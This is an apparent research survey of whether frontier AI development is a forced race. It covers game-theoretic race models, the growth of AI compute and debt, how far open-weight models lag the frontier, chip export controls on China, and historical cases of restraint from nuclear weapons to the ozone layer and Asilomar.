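With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh prove that better safety research makes racing less tempting in their model. It makes a race less dangerous, which alone would make racing more tempting, but it also reduces what a company gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety, and this second effect is larger.

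These companies care only about profit, and disaster matters to them only because it ends their income, yet they can still restrain each other. This seriously weakens the claim that self-interest forces a race. But pacing requires the leader to wait while the follower catches up, which it won't do if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety. In the middle range, a leader also loses by slowing down if its rival is committed to racing, though in one example the loss is only about 1.5% of the value of racing.

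Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness can help, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude about information. If companies can hide their internal models for a time, one can cheat on a slowdown and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing becomes impossible if that delay is long enough. The two results are compatible because a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model that learns about its rivals can only adjust its own recklessness, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it can also respond to cheating by speeding up, and that prospect deters cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows how much depends on such signals. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again, and under some conditions both companies race forever because neither expects the other to stop and neither ever sees a sign that the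 other has stopped.

Other models deal directly with states. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a superintelligence race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because it might lead to war, political upheaval at home, or uncontrolled AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a US–China game could create conditions for cooperation.

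Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add unequal rivals. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from losing control, C, in multiples of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where small leads matter a lot, a race is unavoidable under their formulas if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if the other did. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

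Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. This front-runner would pause once C passed about 1.4, regardless of what the laggard did. The laggard, who has much less to lose by gambling, would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, even if the front-runner paused. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion". It suggests that the country that is behind may be the hardest to bring into a pause. Their pause is mild, though, because one of the two states still eventually wins, safely. A permanent ban might suit the laggard better.

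### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the best case on the other side. He argues that a disaster that strikes everyone can't deter anyone, however large it is. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss from a disaster and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who waits expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a player deploys whenever πV exceeds I.

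Take π = 80% and I = 10. Each player then deploys once AGI is worth 12.5. If disaster causes a loss of 100, deployment isn't worth the risk in itself until AGI is worth 37.5. If the loss is 500, that threshold rises to 137.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the region, but players still deploy at 12.5. Tan infers that even a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race.

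The right-hand column of the tables above shows the same result. Against a racer, A expects 50 − 550p by racing and −500p by holding back, so racing is better at any p below 100%. Tan is right about a player who is certain that the rival will deploy. But he compares only leading and following, and leaves out the outcome in which both wait. He says that he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, and contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the players can still choose whether to start. So his result can't show that a race was unavoidable.

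It also depends on the two disaster terms being equal. Tan assumes the chance of safe AGI rises with the time spent on safety research. If the leader's withdrawal lets the follower spend a few more months on that research, the follower runs a lower risk of disaster than the leader would have, and D no longer cancels.

Tan's most worrying result is that a player who believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, which he calls the "saviour premium". If the loss from disaster, D, is 500 and a company thinks its AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the premium is 50. The premium grows with D, so those who fear disaster most may have the strongest motive to hurry. If each rival thinks its own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

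### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace has argued for years that people call AI an arms race without checking the incentives. Her 2022 essay describes three games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit and a player with more weapons takes the other's ten, so both build. In a "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so no sane player builds. In the third game, which falls between these, building brings a 50% chance of doom. A lone builder expects −1, two builders expect −6 each, and someone who abstains while the other builds expects −10. Each player should copy the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

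Grace also built a spreadsheet to test a case where racing seems obviously right. In it, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent has somewhat worse judgement and puts all its effort into speed. The best choice in her model is still to go as slowly as possible, because half of one's safety work also benefits the opponent, and making the opponent safer is worth more than a chance of winning recklessly. This result depends on the opponent using the research, and she admits that her models "probably aren't very good". She claimed only that the answer is sensitive to many plausible numbers.

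In 2023 she made the case in Time, comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that Bob might sprint for the riches, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. She added that the payoffs differ from person to person. Most people may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal.

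Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the objection that companies say they are racing and plainly are. She argues that acting as if they are in a race doesn't show that their incentives reward racing, since people can play chess as hard as they like in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares AI development to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She argues that a city has no reason to want the biggest horse in its own town square just because other cities are bringing horses in.

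This is a good argument against telling people that they ought to race. It is weaker as a prediction because, as Roussel and colleagues point out, players act on the risk they perceive. One player who underestimates the risk can therefore turn a stag hunt into a race. Suppose the true risk in the worked example is 10%, and A believes this but B thinks it is 2%. B will race whatever A does. A can work this out, and if a second racer adds no further risk, A's best reply is to race too, for an expected payoff of −5.

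Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving towards caution, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is fairly weak evidence, since a government can found an institute without giving up anything it wants. The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control, and that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of doom at 10% or more. By their own estimates, some of the people in the race may already be in a stag hunt. But those estimates are of the overall chance that AI ends badly, while p is the danger created by racing when the rival would have held back.

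### What makes racing compulsory

A player has to race if it believes the risk is low compared with the prize (below 6.7% in the example). It also has to race if it expects its rival to race and thinks that joining in adds little to the danger. If neither condition holds, it can choose whether to race, even in a fiercely competitive industry.

Some of the numbers behind these beliefs are hard to change. How much a developer gains by skipping precautions depends mostly on the technology. Adding capable rivals also makes cooperation harder in a stag hunt. With p at 10%, A should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that nobody else will race. A single rival who is 90% likely to hold back meets that threshold. But four such rivals, deciding independently, would all hold back only 66% of the time, so A should race if one racer is enough to make the deal fail.

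Other numbers depend on what people do. Research and warning signs can change what players believe about the risk, and openness about internal models can give them more confidence in each other. Rivals can also agree to share the gains from safer AI. If that raised the value of joint restraint from 60 to 80, the switch would come at 3.3% instead of 6.7%. In Tan's model, a follower who could count on half the prize would have no reason to go first. Tan also proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause.

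Companies have a simpler remedy, because governments can change their payoffs. Even at p = 2%, where racing is dominant, a company gains only 28 by racing against a cautious rival and 49 by racing against a racer. A guaranteed penalty of 50 for racing would therefore make holding back the best choice in both cases, if it applied to every serious competitor. Nobody can impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so they would have to rely on shared beliefs about the danger and enough trust to act on them. But Grace noticed that when a government says it would slow down if only its rival did, the rival can propose that both slow down. If the United States won't slow AI only because China would press ahead, China should expect it to accept such a proposal.

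## How strong is the economic momentum behind AI, and where could it be interrupted?

A penalty can deter an AI company only if it outweighs what the company gains by continuing, and those gains have become very large. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Much of the money goes into compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for that quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

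The research institute Epoch AI tracks the same growth in physical terms. These rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except for total chip capacity, which comes from Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training it | 3.5× | 7 months |
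| Total capacity of all AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity of the new chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 21 months |

These trends can't all continue for long. Training compute is growing faster than the world's stock of chips, so each generation of frontier models uses a larger share of that stock. Developers have also been making training runs about 40% longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and developers have economic reasons not to go beyond that. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only three- or fourfold a year, unless developers added chips faster than they do now.

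Cost is probably the harder limit. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $12 billion in two years and $150 billion in four. Nobody could pay for that out of today's revenue. The trend can last only while revenue keeps growing very fast, or while lenders and investors believe it will.

### Spending before the revenue arrives

Anthropic's amended stock-market filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. Contracts like these drive development because a company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them will want to use them.

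These compute commitments are also a weak point. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of demand, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its compute bill for the twelve months after September is $70.7 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion over the same period, and it has other costs to cover, so it has to keep growing. Revenue is still growing, but Nolan reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

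Even so, Anthropic had enough money at the end of September to cover such bills for about two years, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic also filed to sell about $60 billion of shares. Under its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the new shareholders couldn't force the company to speed up or slow down.

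The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, borrow to build data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. By the start of October, the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt of all kinds issued that year, according to Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026).

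The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker is then funding its own sales, which makes them weaker evidence of demand. If investors come to expect lower profits, the AI company loses its funding, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its investment, and their lenders suffer too. The Bank reports that investors' expectations about AI earnings have already swung repeatedly since July.

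A crash would probably interrupt the development of frontier models more than the use of existing ones. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models, and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company short of cash could cut its research spending and live for a while on revenue from existing models. The data centres would remain, as the optical fibre of the 1990s did after many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, and their new owners could rent them out cheaply. Existing AI might then spread faster while new models came more slowly. But a government that saw AI as a military necessity might pay for frontier development itself.

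### How a capability gets cheaper

The first developer to reach a new capability usually pays a great deal for it. Researchers then find ways to get the same result with less compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

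At exactly threefold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion today costs about $4 million after five years:

| Years from now | Cost of today's $1 billion capability | What $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |
| 5 | $4 million | $243 billion |

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe both of these changes in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The middle column shows the *access effect*, where more people can afford to train a model of a given quality as the cost falls. The last column shows the *performance effect*, where everyone gets better performance from the same budget. A start-up with $4 million can eventually build a model that only the richest companies could build five years earlier, but by then those companies are building better ones.

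The paper concludes that big spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments should prepare for those capabilities to become widely available later. The big spenders' lead is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants to write a computer virus only needs a model good enough to do it.

The $4 million estimate could be too high or too low. If the threefold fall comes from better algorithms alone, and chip performance per dollar also keeps growing about 1.5-fold each year, the cost after five years is nearer $560,000. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help most at large scale, so small developers may have benefited much less than average.

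Still, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability has clearly fallen. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took little more than a quarter as much compute as training GPT-4.

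### Copying

Better algorithms don't seem to fully explain how quickly followers catch up. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training it took eleven times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls threefold a year, an elevenfold drop takes more than two years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score in under six months. The compute estimates may be wrong, or the tests may overstate Kimi's ability, but followers can also learn from the leader.

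One way to do that is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can be much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had distilled from its own larger model, R1. OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too.

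A company can look for customers who send suspiciously many questions, and hide its model's reasoning. These measures make distillation harder, but a company that sells answers can't entirely stop people from using them to train other models. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it get ahead. This somewhat supports Larks's suggestion that a pause by the leader would also slow its followers.

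Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the training altogether.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. No other open-weight model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagship models that Raschka lists were two to six months behind at release.

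Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The difference is presumably because developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the public tests. By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because outside companies that host open models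 sometimes run them badly and developers of closed models may have seen some of the private questions.

The private tests are probably a better guide to real work, so the true lag may be closer to eight months than three. All of these figures are also measured from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in *The Epoch Brief* in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users. The lag gives defenders limited time to prepare.

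### Where the supply chain is narrow

Frontier AI depends on a few suppliers, some of which would be very hard to replace. The most extreme case is the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. To make the light, each machine hits droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chip makers began mass production with EUV only around 2019, so even a well-funded rival would probably need many years to build a competing machine.

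The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and didn't start production there until late 2024, even though it already had the expertise. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers right beside the processor so that data can move quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

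The largest data centres now need almost a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre of that size takes about two years to build. A shortage of power can delay a project, but nobody can withhold electricity from the whole industry as the Dutch government can withhold EUV machines, because many countries know how to build power stations.

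These companies are in a handful of countries, mostly allies of the United States, which makes the supply chain unusually easy to control for an industry of this size. But controlling it would require those governments to agree, and companies that make a lot of money from AI to turn customers away.

### The export controls on China

The best test of all this began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The first version covered only chips that were very fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and legally sold the result, the H800. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. The United States closed this loophole in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions in December 2024.

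US controls on chip exports to China then became less strict. In 2025 the US government blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but allowed it again a few months later. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The controls have changed over time and had gaps, so they haven't tested what a complete cutoff would do.

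China has ended up with much less compute than the United States. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies have also spent far more, so the export controls can't explain the whole difference. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

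Smugglers have evaded some of the restrictions. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre in late 2026 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Smuggling on that scale can supply many research groups and some large training runs, but it can't easily supply an industry. Chinese companies have also rented compute in data centres abroad, which is often legal.

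China has been slow to replace foreign chips and chipmaking machines with its own. The Chinese chip maker SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Huawei, whose AI chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, used intermediaries to get TSMC to make a large number of processor parts, until TSMC found out and stopped the supply in 2024. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

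People still disagree about whether the export controls have worked. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called them a failure in 2025, arguing that they had halved his company's share of the Chinese market and given Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. He has a financial interest in that conclusion, but he may be right that customers who can't rely on foreign chips will invest in local ones. Responding to the excitement over DeepSeek in January 2025, Amodei, whose company competes with the Chinese developers, argued that the controls would matter more once frontier AI needed millions of chips.

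The lag figures are ambiguous evidence on whether the chip controls are slowing China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a gap of three to ten months looks small when the United States has received seven times as much compute. That suggests that copying and clever engineering make up for a lot of missing chips. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has widened since January 2025, and that it is much the same for Chinese open models alone. The widening is roughly what one would expect if the controls took a couple of years to have an effect, or if American companies had simply spent more.

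### How long could control of chips delay the frontier?

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, the effective compute behind a frontier model will grow fifteenfold a year. At that rate, if some dangerous system needs a thousand times as much effective compute as today's best model, developers would reach that level in about two and a half years.

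If every developer had to stop increasing its training compute, better algorithms alone would take a little over six years to provide the thousandfold gain. Researchers also need compute for experiments that improve algorithms. If having fewer chips for experiments halved the pace of that progress, so that each threefold gain took two years, the thousandfold gain would take twelve and a half years. Across these two cases, a cap on chips would delay the system by between four and ten years. The thousandfold figure is invented, and there may be no such clear threshold, but the calculation gives an idea of how long the delay could be.

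The delay could be much shorter if AI systems took over the research. If they made algorithms ten times as efficient each year, the thousandfold gain would take three years, even with no growth in training compute. The delay could also be much shorter if the cap did not apply to everyone. A rival outside it that started with a tenth as much compute and multiplied it by 2.5 each year would catch up with the capped developers in about two and a half years. A treaty to limit compute would therefore need to include China and allow inspections.

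Chip controls do much less to slow the spread of existing AI capabilities. They can limit how many copies of a model a country runs and how quickly it can train its own, but a country with a tenth of America's chips can still download an open-weight model on the day it comes out. To keep a capability from spreading, a developer would have to protect the weights from theft, restrict what customers can learn from the model's answers, and hope that nobody else publishes an equivalent. Over the past two years, somebody else has usually published one within a year.

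## Have societies ever given up a technology they wanted?

The chip controls on China date only from 2022, so they can't show whether governments can hold back a technology for decades. Older technologies have longer records, and the two main collections of cases argue that restraint is more common than most of us assume.

### What counts as restraint

*Paths Untaken*, an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. When Maas described the survey behind the essay to other researchers, it contained about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said still needed much more analysis.

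The survey is much broader than the definition because it includes delays that nobody chose. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases suggest that a weak obstacle can delay a profitable machine for a long time, but not that people can stop one on purpose.

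States have also given up weapons deliberately. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material meant for scattering over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.

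Some of Maas's cases look weaker on inspection. He says early electric cars lost out because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but their poor battery range explains at least as much. He lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, as abandoned, but the United States launched the needles in 1963 and they worked. Communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. He also lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles, which the United States gave up in the 1960s, but Russia claims to have flown one more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (Maas, 2022), a version of the essay for a discussion forum, he calls it an initial primer and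 says he isn't yet convinced that restraint is the right strategy for AI.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, sets a stricter test. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. That excludes inventions that would have ruined their owners. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick promising ones to study.

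AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of three technologies that societies have passed up. It puts geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It gives a similar total for COVID-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might also have saved 100,000 to a million lives. Its estimate for nuclear power is much lower, at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the countries that rejected it, plus thousands of lives lost to dirtier fuels.

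These are gains to society, though, and they tempt a developer only if it can collect some of them. A company that cooled the planet, for example, couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that the real temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The difficulty of collecting is also a big difference from AI, which customers already pay for.

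The same essay gives a plausible account of how restraint works. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would lose its standing with doctors, which might hurt it more than a fine. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists can also start avoiding a subject early. Few of them would study geoengineering until 2006, when a leading climate journal published an essay in favour of doing so. Two years later there were more than twenty times as many papers on it, so such a taboo can also collapse quickly.

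### Nuclear weapons

In *The President's News Conference* (March 1963), John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and there are nine today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the secret study behind his fears, which named eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them never did, and South Africa built six warheads and then took them apart.

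Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected the bomb to spread "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. A warning that people act on will often look like a bad prediction later. But the ban still allowed underground tests, so it can't explain much of the gap between his forecast and what happened, and forecasters remained pessimistic long after it was signed. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, with independent experts more pessimistic than intelligence agencies.

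Forecasters overestimated how many countries would follow the United States in building nuclear weapons, but they underestimated how soon the most determined one, the Soviet Union, would do so. In the best-known case, American intelligence reported in 1949 that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one a few months later.

Asterisk argues that few countries have the bomb because most governments decided its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies that went without it and pressured those that hesitated. After India's test in 1974, exporters of nuclear equipment tightened their rules, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Governments that cheated risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Asterisk compares in its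 early years to a white picket fence, now has 191 signatories.

West Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons of their own, but they gave up less than it seems because American weapons protected them. The countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint. The American and Soviet arsenals were still enormous when the Cold War ended, and SIPRI counts about 12,187 warheads worldwide today. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

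There was one serious attempt to stop the nuclear arms race near its start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others prepared for the American government in March 1946. The report proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, while the United States handed over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June, made it harsher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much.

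Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Each plan required the other side to take the big risk first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

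Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests all over the world, and that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda. They also see some hope in the fact that a proposal for a world monopoly on uranium, which would normally have sounded absurd, became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

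Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons but did fairly well at nonproliferation. Having nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five is a great success if each new one adds some risk, but nine superintelligent systems would be a complete failure if a single one could endanger everyone. AI Impacts raises this difficulty about its own cases, since someone who fears nuclear waste would think two power stations about twice as bad as one.

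### Poison gas and biological weapons

The clearest failure of restraint came earlier, with poison gas. At The Hague in 1899, governments including Germany and France agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry, which made chlorine in bulk for peaceful purposes. On 22 April 1915, with the war in the west deadlocked, German soldiers near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Because the soldiers had fired no projectiles, German officials could claim that Germany had kept to the letter of the agreement. Britain retaliated with chlorine five months later. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

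Governments gave up nothing when they made the promise of 1899, and no inspections or penalties backed it. It lasted until one side thought that gas might win a battle. But in 1925 governments agreed in Geneva to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the main armies in Europe didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though they had large stocks. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to deter them.

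Biological weapons came closer to a real ban. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped weaker countries. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

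The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

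AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts biological weapons among its examples of restraint because no country openly has a programme, but admits that the Soviet deception is a problem. That deception is a serious problem for anyone who wants a similar treaty on AI. The United States could tolerate being cheated for twenty years because it had other ways to deter an attack, but a country that secretly kept developing AI during a halt might gain an advantage that its rivals couldn't offset.

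### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and safe to breathe, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosols four years later, but the industry disputed the science and world production recovered. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

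Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, which rich countries reached in 1996. Poorer countries got more time, as well as money to help them switch, and members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Every country has now joined.

Substitutes made this much easier, since people could keep their refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, had worked on alternatives and could hope to sell them once everyone had to switch. A rule that bound every producer suited DuPont better than cutting back alone, because rivals could no longer undercut it with the old product. Some of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

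Cheating was also easy to detect, at least in the long run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect AI training runs, which leave no trace in the air.

### Editing genes and mirror life

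In biology, researchers have twice asked for restraint before anyone was hurt. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a cancer-causing gene. Scientists around the world seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still prohibited a few of the most dangerous ones.

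The general halt lasted seven months. American officials turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the work was safer than feared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is therefore a poor example of a society giving up a technology, because the halt was a short delay that gave people time to write rules.

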